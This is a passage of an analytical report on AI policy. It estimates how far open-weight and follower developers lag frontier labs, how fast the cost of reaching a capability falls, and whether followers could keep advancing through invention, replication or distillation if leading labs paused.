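Cloutier and colleagues argue that the gap between open and closed models is shrinking fast. They divide the history of language models into three eras, choose benchmarks suited to each, and measure how long open models took to match the closed model that began the era. In the reasoning era, which began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, this took 8.5 months. In the current era of agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six. They conclude that the gap roughly halves with each era, which would put it at around 17 months in the first era.

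Three eras are not many data points, and six months is well over half of 8.5. The leaders have also sped up, with OpenAI and Anthropic together releasing a model every 51 days on average in the current era, compared with every 120 days in the reasoning era. At the current rate they would release almost three models in 4.8 months, compared with about two in 8.5 months at the old rate. Counted in releases, the followers are no closer, though each release may be a smaller step than it used to be.

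The lag also appears to shrink if the trend line starts at DeepSeek-V3 and to grow if it starts at DeepSeek-R1, which came out less than a month later. On yaroslavvb's graph, the lag peaks at 9.8 months with V3 in December 2024 and then falls steeply. In the 17-benchmark analysis, the lag is smallest in January 2025, when R1 appeared, and grows from then on. V3 was a general-purpose model and matched an old Claude model, whereas R1 was a dedicated reasoning model, trained to reason at length before answering, and matched o1-preview, released four months earlier.

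*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) shows how unreliable trend lines for the lag between open-weight and frontier models can be. In June, Dborin fitted a line to the lag on the Intelligence Index and found that it would reach zero on December 3. When he repeated the exercise on 18 separate measures from Artificial Analysis, the average lag was almost flat at just under five months. The title was a joke. On December 3, the lag was 93 days by Raschka's count.

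Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) allows a similar extrapolation. It uses data from the evaluation group METR on the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Mozilla puts the lag at about 4.4 months, and finds that this task length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months, in the summer of 2027. But followers have often improved faster than leaders for a while, usually just after a leader has shown them something new to copy.

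If anything, measurements from this autumn suggest that the gap has widened. On the Intelligence Index, the best open model was nine points behind the best closed one in June and three points behind on September 1, according to Mozilla. By December 4, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Artificial Analysis changes the tests between versions of the index, so the three figures are not strictly comparable, but they are consistent with Mozilla's remark that the gap resets with every release cycle.

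For cyber skills, UK AISI found that the lag narrowed from 6–10 months for open models released between January and September 2025 to 4–7 months by mid-2026. Barry's later figure of six to seven months is at the upper end of the newer range, but it comes from different tests. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation. The Chinese models released so far do not yet show this predicted widening, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's release-day lag was a month shorter than Kimi K3's.

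The evidence doesn't support a confident claim that the lag is growing or shrinking. Since 2024 the public lag has mostly stayed between two and seven months, and single releases have moved it more than any trend has. Three to four months is a reasonable estimate for general scores on public tests, but six to eight months seems a better guess for long or unfamiliar tasks.

### Models that the public never sees

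Every estimate so far measures the lag from the date a closed model becomes public or, at best, the date its maker announces it. But the frontier also includes the leading labs' unreleased models. Epoch's index leaves out models without enough public benchmark results, and Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

The correction needs two numbers, because followers also finish their models some time before they publish them:

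true lag = public lag + leader's delay before release − follower's delay before release.

Leading developers can take months to release a model after they finish training it. OpenAI released GPT-4 218 days after finishing its training, according to Cloutier and colleagues. They also estimate that if Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, the public waited 114 days for Fable 5, which they treat as its general release. Amazon released the weights of Ergo 175 days after Fable 5 came out. On that estimate, Ergo's release came 289 days, or about nine and a half months, after Mythos finished training. The gap between when the two models finished training is shorter by however long Amazon held Ergo before publishing it.

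Outsiders rarely know how long open-weight companies hold a finished model before release, but these companies have a motive to publish quickly, since a model that is three months old attracts much less attention. If the leaders typically hold a model for four months and the followers for one, a public lag of three to four months means a true lag of six or seven. On private tests, where the public lag is eight to ten months, the true lag would be about a year. These figures are illustrative, and the four months rests on one estimated case, but making no correction would mean assuming that both sides release equally fast.

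Cloutier and colleagues argue that longer safety testing at the leading labs does not explain why open models seem to be catching up sooner. Long release delays are not new, and GPT-4's was longer than the one they estimate for Mythos. These delays make the true lag longer than the public one in every era.

That may soon stop being true. Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models, and if other labs do the same, the best public score for a closed model will stay where it is while open models keep improving. The lag in public scores would shrink to nothing, even if the leading labs were still advancing internally. Someone working only from published scores could then report that open models had caught up when they were a year behind.

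If the labs instead stop training as well as releasing models, followers would have to catch up with the best unreleased model. That would take longer than any public index suggests, and only the labs and any evaluators they let inside would know how much longer.

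## How fast does it get cheaper to reach a given capability?

The second premise of the undermining argument is that private developers behind the frontier can afford to continue. Whether they can depends on how fast the cost of keeping up with the leaders rises while the leaders are still advancing, and how fast the cost of matching them falls once they stop.

### The rising cost of the frontier

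According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, and the cost of training them grows 3.5× a year. Better chips account for the difference, because a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing each year (3.5 × 1.5 ≈ 5).

The cost of the most expensive single training run has grown more slowly of late. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* estimates that it had reached hundreds of millions of dollars by July 2026, roughly ten times what GPT-4 cost in 2023, which is only about a doubling each year. But outsiders can estimate the cost of only the runs they know about. The largest run of known size is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate, and the leading labs may well have done larger ones in private.

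Company budgets show no such slowing. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Epoch AI, *The finances of AI*). OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*). Much of that money pays for serving customers, so a follower wouldn't need to match all of it.

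### Cheaper chips

The average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023, after inflation. Epoch AI calculated this by dividing the combined peak speed of the chips sold in each quarter by what buyers paid for them, and gives a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Performance per dollar grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

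Performance per dollar varies widely between buyers, which the average doesn't show. In the third quarter of 2025, Nvidia's GB300 delivered about seven times as much peak performance per dollar as the H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. Google's own TPU v6e delivered about 2.5 times as much as the GB300, mainly because Google pays close to manufacturing cost, without Nvidia's profit margin. Peak performance is an imperfect guide to real work, which also depends on memory and the connections between chips. A private laggard that has to buy from Nvidia, or that can't legally buy Nvidia's best chips, gets less from the hardware trend than 49% a year suggests.

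### Better algorithms and data

Algorithmic progress matters more than hardware and is much harder to measure. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) points out that existing estimates differ by an order of magnitude. The estimates measure somewhat different things, and those that include more kinds of improvement are generally higher.

At the low end, *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* holds training data and model size fixed and finds that algorithms improve by about 1.6× a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of running a model that reaches a given benchmark score has fallen 5× to 10× a year. Better algorithms account for about 3× a year, and cheaper hardware and competition between sellers account for the rest.

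Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at 6×. They first placed 179 models on a single capability scale, an early version of the ECI. Then they looked at families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes, to see how much capability extra compute buys when nothing else changes. Multiplying compute by *e* (about 2.7) added 0.168 units on average. Frontier models were gaining about 0.297 units a year beyond what their extra compute explained, so a year of progress was worth

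e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6 times the compute.

The answer depends heavily on the first number. The Llama 2 family alone gives 4× a year, the Llama 3.1 family gives 20×, and the full range is 1× to 50×.

None of these methods properly counts post-training, where much recent progress has happened. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, Anson Ho's best guess with post-training included is 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. Ho says this guess could easily change.

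The highest estimates are for catch-up, meaning how fast the compute needed for a capability falls once somebody has reached it, which is the kind of progress that matters most for developers who are behind. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), takes a series of scores on the Intelligence Index. For each score, it finds the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and fits a line through them. The compute needed falls 16× a year on the median line, and about 60× a year on a weighted average. The standard estimate for 2012 to 2023, which covered only pretraining, was about 3× a year.

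Critics on LessWrong had some reason to doubt the method. The estimated yearly fall in training compute ranges from about 2× for one score to 30,000× for another, and some estimates rest on only two or three models. Newer models also tend to be better tuned to benchmarks, which makes them look more efficient than they are. Reasoning models do more of their computing when someone uses them, so their training compute understates the total needed to get an answer. The post's author doesn't fully trust the headline estimate either, and expects a fall of about 20× over the next year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×. The most persistent critic, when asked for a forecast, predicted about 13×. The two forecasts are closer than the argument suggested, and both are well above 3×.

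Catch-up can be this fast partly because followers can copy existing models. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the compute, but someone had to train the teacher first. Ho suspects that better data, including synthetic data written by other models, explains most of the recent gains. If efficiency improved 10× a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, and their designs don't look different enough to account for that. None of this shows whether efficiency would keep improving if the leaders stopped.

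Small developers may also gain less from new algorithms than large ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to reproduce the 22,000-fold gain in pretraining efficiency that earlier work had found between 2012 and 2023. At small scale, they could account for less than 100× of it. Much of the remainder came from two changes that save more compute in larger runs: the switch to the Transformer design behind today's language models and a better balance between model size and data. In their experiments, the Transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

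If that pattern continued at larger scales, developers with little compute would benefit least from the field's best ideas. These experiments are good evidence about university labs, but they stop at about 10¹⁸ FLOP. Serious private developers behind the frontier, such as Moonshot, train with 10²⁴ FLOP or more, so the experiments are much weaker evidence about them.

### What happens to a billion-dollar model

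If a capability costs *C₀* to reach today, and a dollar spent on training goes *k* times as far each year, then after *t* years it costs

*C(t) = C₀ / kᵗ*.

Here *k* combines both trends. Better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed and better chips reduce the price of each operation, so the two rates multiply:

*k* = hardware improvement × algorithmic improvement.

If *k* = 4, a capability that costs $1 billion now would cost about $62 million after two years and $1 million after five. At today's rate of hardware improvement, *k* = 4 implies algorithmic progress of 2.7× a year. The other rows below combine hardware improvement of 1.49× a year with the more recent estimates of algorithmic progress.

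| Algorithmic progress per year | *k* | After one year | After two years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7× (illustration) | 4 | $250 million | $62 million | $1 million |
| 2× (low end, Epoch AI) | 3 | $330 million | $110 million | $4 million |
| 6× (Ho and colleagues) | 9 | $110 million | $12 million | $17,000 |
| 10× (best guess, Epoch AI) | 15 | $67 million | $4.4 million | $1,300 |
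| 50× (high end, Epoch AI) | 75 | $13 million | $180,000 | 42 cents |

The figures at the bottom of the last column are not credible. Researchers estimated the higher rates from two or three years of data, and a rate that implies a frontier model would cost 42 cents after five years can't last that long. The formula is reasonable for a year or two, which is about as long as most proposed slowdowns would last.

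It is more useful to ask how long a follower has to wait. With a budget *B*, the wait is

*t* = ln(*C₀* / *B*) / ln *k*.

A developer with $10 million would wait a little over four years for the billion-dollar capability at *k* = 3, 20 months at *k* = 15, and 13 months at *k* = 75. Although the estimates of *k* differ by a factor of 25, the waits differ only by a factor of four. On all of these estimates, such a developer could reach the capability during a five-year slowdown but not during a six-week one.

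The same arithmetic gives the cost of following leaders who keep going. Suppose the frontier's cost grows 3.5× a year and a follower stays one year behind. The model it is copying cost 1/3.5 as much as the leaders' current one, and has since become *k* times cheaper to match. At *k* = 4, the follower pays a fourteenth of what the leaders now pay, or about 27% if it is only six months behind. These are large discounts, but the follower's cost still grows 3.5× a year for as long as the leaders' does. If the leaders pause, the follower's cost instead falls *k*-fold a year.

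That is a substantial difference between pausing and pacing. Under pacing, the leaders continue to raise the price of keeping up, only less quickly.

### Do the rich keep their advantage?

Cheaper training also helps the leaders. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish an access effect from a performance effect. Suppose a leader has $1 billion to spend, a follower has $10 million, and training becomes four times as efficient. The access effect is that the follower can now build what would have cost $40 million, and so reach capabilities that only richer developers had before. The performance effect is that the leader can now build what would have cost $4 billion, which may be something no one has built yet.

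The leader still has a hundred times as much effective compute as the follower, and it still reaches each new capability first. If the leader pauses, it stops using efficiency gains to reach new capabilities (the performance effect), but followers can still use them to reach a given capability with less compute (the access effect).

The value of a hundredfold advantage in compute is disputed. On Ho and colleagues' scale, each tenfold increase in training compute adds about 0.39 units of capability, and the frontier was rising by 0.55 units a year. A developer with a tenth of the leader's training compute and equally good methods would be about eight months behind (six to ten, depending on the Llama family used). With a hundredth, it would be about 17 months behind. The eight-month figure is close to the lags that researchers measure for open-weight models on harder tests, though distillation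 and differences in method also affect those lags.

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that the gap in training loss between leader and follower will shrink. Training loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. It falls more and more slowly as compute grows, towards a floor that no amount of compute can get below. Suppose a hundredfold increase in compute halves a model's distance from the floor. If the follower is 0.2 above the floor, a leader with a hundred times the compute is 0.1 above it. After both scale up another hundredfold, they are 0.1 and 0.05 above it, so the gap between them has halved from 0.1 to 0.05.

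Even a leader that scales up much faster than everyone else can't go below the floor, so its advantage is never larger than the follower's distance from the floor, which keeps shrinking. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson conclude that even companies whose compute grows exponentially faster than their rivals' will eventually have little advantage in capability.

The mathematics seems right for next-token prediction on a fixed body of data, but inferring usefulness from loss is doubtful. A small improvement in prediction may separate a model that can finish a week-long hacking operation from one that gets stuck halfway, and returns to compute show no sign so far of running out on the capability scale. Leading developers also change what they train for. When they added reinforcement learning on coding and mathematics, their progress no longer followed the same loss curve.

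Compute is also useful after a model has been trained. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), a follow-up, extends the framework to developers who have equally good models but unequal amounts of compute to run them. Using more compute on a single task usually improves results predictably for a while, then brings diminishing returns. But a developer with more compute can also keep the compute per task fixed and do many more tasks. That advantage need not shrink, since a company with a hundred times the chips can run a hundred times as many copies of the same model.

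The Meek Models argument gives stronger reason to expect that laggards will eventually reach dangerous capabilities than that they will compete with the leaders. Reaching those capabilities may be enough to cause trouble for a slowdown, because a group doesn't have to outspend Google to build a model that can attack a power grid.

### Frontier performance on a gaming card

In August 2025 Epoch AI reported that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by 6 to 12 months on four benchmarks. The models had up to about 40 billion parameters, and the card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, sold for under $2,500. Epoch cautioned that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer.

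This result is about running a model, not training one. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while a few are enough to run it. The owner of a gaming card gets last year's frontier performance because a company with a data centre trained a small model and published its weights. If no company did that, the card would be of little use for catching up. Barnett thinks governance based on compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer card were enough to *train* a catastrophically dangerous model, but nothing in Epoch's finding suggests that this is close.

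### How many models will pass each level

Falling chip prices and rising investment also let more developers afford training runs of a given size. Two forecasts from spring 2025 give numerical estimates of the effect.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies Grok 3, in February 2025, as the first model in its data estimated to have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The paper projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. The 2030 total would be about 60 if investment stalls after the data centres already under construction, and more than 500 if investment booms.

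Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast 45 to 148 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 103 to 306 above 10²⁵. They also forecast that the number of new models within a factor of ten of the largest run to date will hardly grow, with a median of 14 to 16 a year through 2028. The forecast implies that many developers will pass today's frontier scale, but the group near the frontier at any given time will stay small.

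Both forecasts count models, and one company can release several, so the number of separate developers is lower. On the other hand, both rely on a database of notable models that misses many smaller ones. In 2025 the database included only 156 of at least 324 models above 10²³ FLOP.

Neither forecast includes algorithmic progress, which lets a training run of a given size produce a more capable model each year. At Ho's best guess of 10× a year, a capability that needs 10²⁷ FLOP at the end of 2026 would need 10²⁵ by the end of 2028, and runs of that size should be common by then. The number of developers able to reach a fixed capability should therefore grow faster than the number able to reach a fixed amount of compute, which makes the unilateralist's curse worse the longer a pause lasts.

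### What the price of a training run leaves out

All the cost figures so far cover only the final training run, which produces the released model. Before that run, developers do experiments, generate data, and train models they never release.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's research spending on compute in 2024. Using stock-market filings, they estimated the share at 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, both Chinese companies. A developer that repeated all the research itself would therefore need to spend roughly four to ten times the price of the final run.

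Followers should be able to skip much of this spending, since the leaders have already found out what works. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea, but Z.ai's does not, and MiniMax's falls to about 12% without its video models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* concludes that copying has not eliminated the cost of experiments. The data cover only three companies and have wide error bars, so they can't show how much of the spending was necessary. Some of it may have gone toward trying something new.

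Staff and customers cost money as well. Epoch AI broke down the spending of three companies in 2025:

| | Anthropic (full year) | MiniMax (nine months) | Z.ai (six months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.5 billion | $53 million | $27 million |
| Research compute | $4.1 billion | $142 million | $183 million |
| Serving users | $2.7 billion | $38 million | $9 million |
| Staff | } $2.9 billion | $48 million | $72 million |
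| Other | } with staff | $86 million | $48 million |
| Total spending | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |

(The Anthropic figures come from press reports of its projections and are less certain than the other two.)

Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs for the models MiniMax released in 2025 cost around $32 million, about a tenth of what the company spent in nine months. A private laggard that releases nothing could avoid the cost of serving users, and one that publishes its weights can leave most of that cost to others. Neither can avoid paying researchers, whose salaries don't fall *k*-fold each year. By the time a final run costs $1 million under the formula, staff would be by far the larger expense for a company like Z.ai, which spent $72 million on them in half a year.

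Of the two Chinese companies, MiniMax spent almost six times its revenue and Z.ai more than eleven times. Both could continue only because investors covered the losses.

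## Would followers keep advancing if the leaders stopped?

Money and chips let a follower keep training models, but they don't guarantee that the models keep getting better. Imagine two companies that are each four months behind the frontier. One does its own research and reaches each result four months after the leaders. The other copies whatever the leaders release, which takes it four months. If the leaders pause, the first company passes them after four months, while the second nearly catches up and then stalls. As long as the leaders keep moving, both companies have the same lag, so measuring it can't show which one is able to advance on its own.

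Real followers are somewhere between these two, and nobody knows quite where. mtslive's *America First* points to a tension in the American debate, where some people warn both that Chinese labs would overtake the United States if it slowed down and that Chinese labs progress mainly by borrowing from American models. If the second claim is mostly right, slowing the American labs would slow everyone, even without a treaty.

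Epoch AI's April 2026 essay *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes three ways that compute-poor developers, those with roughly a tenth or less of a leading lab's computing power, could try to catch up. They can invent better methods, replicate the leaders' methods, or train on the outputs of the leaders' models. Each route closes the gap only if it helps followers more than leaders.

Epoch concludes that all three routes together probably can't make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute, but it is considering followers trying to catch leaders who are still advancing. A follower only has to keep improving to pass leaders who have stopped.

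### Inventing new methods

Better designs and training methods get more capability out of each operation. A chip shortage may even encourage them, since a lab with few chips has more reason to look for savings and loses less when a risky experiment fails. DeepSeek, for example, developed multi-head latent attention, which shrinks the memory a model needs for long texts, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that needs less computation. Other developers can now use both.

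Epoch still expects the leaders to invent more, because they can run more experiments and pay staff more. Early-career researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The biggest advances of the past decade, including the Transformer and reasoning models, came from Google and OpenAI.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 is the best recent evidence that followers can invent things too. In an interview for *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026), Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's business with corporate customers, denied that K3 was a distilled copy and credited its own architecture. Moonshot says this architecture makes K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as K2. Huang also said that a new optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training, gets as much out of 20 trillion tokens as older methods get out of 40 trillion. If both figures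 are right and independent, they multiply to a fivefold gain, close to the sixfold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for the field as a whole. But both of Moonshot's figures come from a company answering a charge of copying.

K3's new methods also build on earlier work. Its attention mechanism, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones, adapts a published method called Gated DeltaNet, according to SemiAnalysis. Because that method was public research and not a leading lab's secret, Moonshot could have built on it whatever Anthropic was doing. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, adds that Chinese labs deliberately build on one another's innovations, so a follower can draw on a dozen rivals' ideas as well as its own.

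A pause by the leaders would do very little to slow the growth of shared ideas, because followers, universities and chip makers would keep adding to them.

### How much compute an invention needs

If inventing a better method took a frontier-sized cluster, only the leaders could do it. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tested this by cataloguing 36 pretraining innovations that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in V3. For each one, Barnett used the original paper to estimate how many operations the experiments took and how powerful the researchers' hardware was.

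Many of the numbers are tiny by current standards. The last column of this table converts some of them into time on one modern chip running at 40% of its peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second.

| Innovation | What it does | Compute used (FLOP) | Time on one modern chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | Splits text into tokens | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 6 hours |
| AdamW | Adjusts the weights during training | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 12 hours |
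| Transformer | Basic design of today's language models | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 28 hours |
| RMSNorm | Keeps values inside the model stable | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 4 days |
| FlashAttention | Speeds up attention by moving less data | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 18 days |

Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations to develop, usually because they do the same mathematics more efficiently and can be checked without a full training run. Some still needed a lot of hardware for a short time. Developing ZeRO, which spreads the memory demands of training over many chips, took the equivalent of about 50 Nvidia H100 chips.

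Barnett then asked which innovations would have been possible with only eight H100s, or with only the total compute used to train GPT-2 in 2019, and found that about half would have been. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries. This favors developers with little compute, since even the smaller Chinese labs have far more than eight chips.

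The compute requirements are rising, though. Among innovations that used a meaningful amount, compute use grew about 2.5× a year (95% confidence interval: 1.9 to 3.4). If that continued to 2028, the median would be around 10²⁴ FLOP, or about what a thousand H100s can do in a month. Moonshot could afford that, but most university groups could not.

The historical figures may also be too low. Barnett counted only the experiments in the published papers, so failed attempts and later tests at larger scale are missing. The catalogue also leaves out post-training and everything the closed labs kept secret. Running the winning experiment takes much less compute than finding out which experiment to run. Google's researchers developed the Transformer on a single machine with eight chips, but a small lab that tested it might have underrated it, because its advantage grows with scale. The study shows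 that a shortage of chips wouldn't stop followers from inventing things, but it can't show how often they would succeed.

### Replicating the leaders' methods

Replicating an advance takes fewer resources than inventing it because somebody else has already found out what works. Knowing that something is possible lets a lab commit people and chips to it with much less risk. Other details spread through papers, gossip and researchers who change jobs.

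Epoch's clearest example is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which made a large jump in predicting the shapes of proteins. Within seven months, a small academic team had built RoseTTAFold, knowing the outline of AlphaFold 2's design but not its exact architecture or training methods. RoseTTAFold scored 80.3 on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90.2 for AlphaFold 2. Epoch estimates that the academics used about half as much compute as DeepMind.

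Reasoning models spread even faster. DeepSeek published R1 four months after OpenAI released o1-preview. Epoch estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, compared with a speculative estimate of 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. The essay also reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the technique about two weeks after OpenAI announced it.

Epoch doubts that replication can close a tenfold gap, partly because a follower that learns a secret today still has to train a model with it. If that takes three months, the leaders gain another three months of progress. Leaders can also copy followers, especially those that publish their weights and methods. Both points matter much less in a pause, because the leaders would make no progress while the follower's training run finished and wouldn't be using the follower's ideas to build anything stronger.

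A pause would end the supply of new advances for followers to replicate, though not immediately. The leading labs have unreleased models and methods, and information about those would keep leaking. But replication took four months for R1 and seven for RoseTTAFold, so the backlog looks more like months of work than years.

After that, followers would have to choose their own direction, and they have little record of doing so. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which a leading lab makes an advance, others work out how it did it, and the gap closes until the next advance. A leading lab began each of the three eras they identify. This counts against the followers, but it comes from a period when they always had something promising to copy, and so had little reason to gamble on unproven ideas. They would have more reason to do so if the leaders stopped producing advances.

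### Learning from the leaders' outputs

In distillation, researchers train one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger model, the teacher. Answers that include the teacher's step-by-step reasoning are especially useful, because the student can learn the method as well as the result.

DeepSeek showed how well this works by distilling R1 into several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. The table gives their scores on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition; MATH, an easier set of competition problems; and GPQA Diamond, a science test.

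| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

(Active parameters are those a model uses for each token. R1 has many more in total.)

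The smallest student model kept most of the teacher's score on MATH but only about a third of it on AIME, so testing on MATH alone would overstate how much ability distillation had transferred.

The procedure took about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, one pass through that data with the 32-billion-parameter student takes about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or three days on eight modern chips. R1 itself took about 5,000 times as much compute. But the student started from a Qwen model that Alibaba had already pretrained at great expense, so the comparison shows only that adding reasoning to an already good model takes little compute.

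Evidence about broader abilities is weaker. Olmo 3, an open model from the research institute Ai2, outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on one-sixth as many tokens. Its developers combined distillation with other improvements, so Epoch treats sixfold as an upper limit on distillation's contribution. OpenAI distils its large models into "mini" versions, and human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. However, the mini models do noticeably worse on some tests, particularly those that require a lot of factual knowledge.

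Epoch guesses, with low confidence, that distillation can reduce the compute a follower needs severalfold across a broad range of skills, and by much more on narrow ones. On Ho and colleagues' capability scale, a three- to sixfold reduction is equivalent to about four to seven months of frontier progress. That is similar to the whole public lag of open-weight models, so followers who are half a year behind with distillation could plausibly be a full year behind without it.

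During a pause, followers could still distill from models that are already public, but those models would no longer improve. Distillation would therefore lower followers' development costs only until they got close to the best model they had access to, and they would have to bear the full cost of going beyond it. In a statement that Anthropic published in July, Amodei wrote that distillation can bring China's best models within a few months of America's but can't make them equal or better.

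A student model trained purely to imitate a teacher does seem limited by the teacher's ability, but other forms of distillation can loosen that limit. A student can learn from several teachers with different strengths. A teacher can also grade a student's attempts during reinforcement learning, and recognising a good answer is often easier than producing one. Lambert thinks that distillation explains much of how open models have kept up, but that it matters less now that post-training depends more on a model's own trial and error. A follower that wants strong agents has to build its own reinforcement learning infrastructure, which it would still have if the leaders stopped.

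### The accusations

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and its terms forbid this use. Anthropic said it detected MiniMax's activity while it was still under way, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. The same month, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security.

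None of the three companies had responded to Anthropic's accusation when TechInformed reported on it.

By September the numbers were much larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributed new campaigns to seven Chinese developers.

| Developer | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not accused | 151 million, May to July |
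| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Z.ai | not accused | 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | not accused | 400,000 in 20 days |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no figure |

(The seventh, SenseTime, allegedly bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude.)

Epoch converts these figures into tokens using Lambert's suggestion of about 10,000 tokens per exchange. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in the February report would then come to 1.5 billion tokens, less than half of what it took to distil R1, so they are a poor explanation for DeepSeek's success up to that point. MiniMax's total would be over 100 billion tokens, which Lambert thinks is enough to improve a model's post-training meaningfully. The later totals may overstate the training data, because Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek and Moonshot also passed some of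 their own customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as their own.

In September, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), made a stronger claim in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They named six companies and called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". If that were true, followers would slow sharply in a pause. But the agencies infer it from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, and a company can distill on a huge scale without depending on it. The agencies are also careless about dates in their account of DeepSeek. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the sources for R1 and V3, which DeepSeek had released months before either model existed. They may have had later updates to R1 and V3 in mind, but they don't mention any.

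Moonshot has disputed the most specific charge, that it trained Kimi K3 on Claude Fable 5. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, who said that Fable became public on July 1 and K3 came out on July 15, and joked that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Fable was released in early June, which would allow about five weeks. Moonshot could not have pretrained a 2.8-trillion-parameter model on Fable's outputs in either period. But it could have used them in the last stages of post-training, and it could have used older Claude models for much longer.

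Li reports that Dean Ball of OpenAI, while attacking K3's release, acknowledged that distillation alone could not have produced the model's performance. Anastasios Angelopoulos, chief executive of the model-ranking company Arena, told The Information that K3 challenges the idea that Chinese open models advance simply by learning from American ones. At the end of September, OpenAI nevertheless accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

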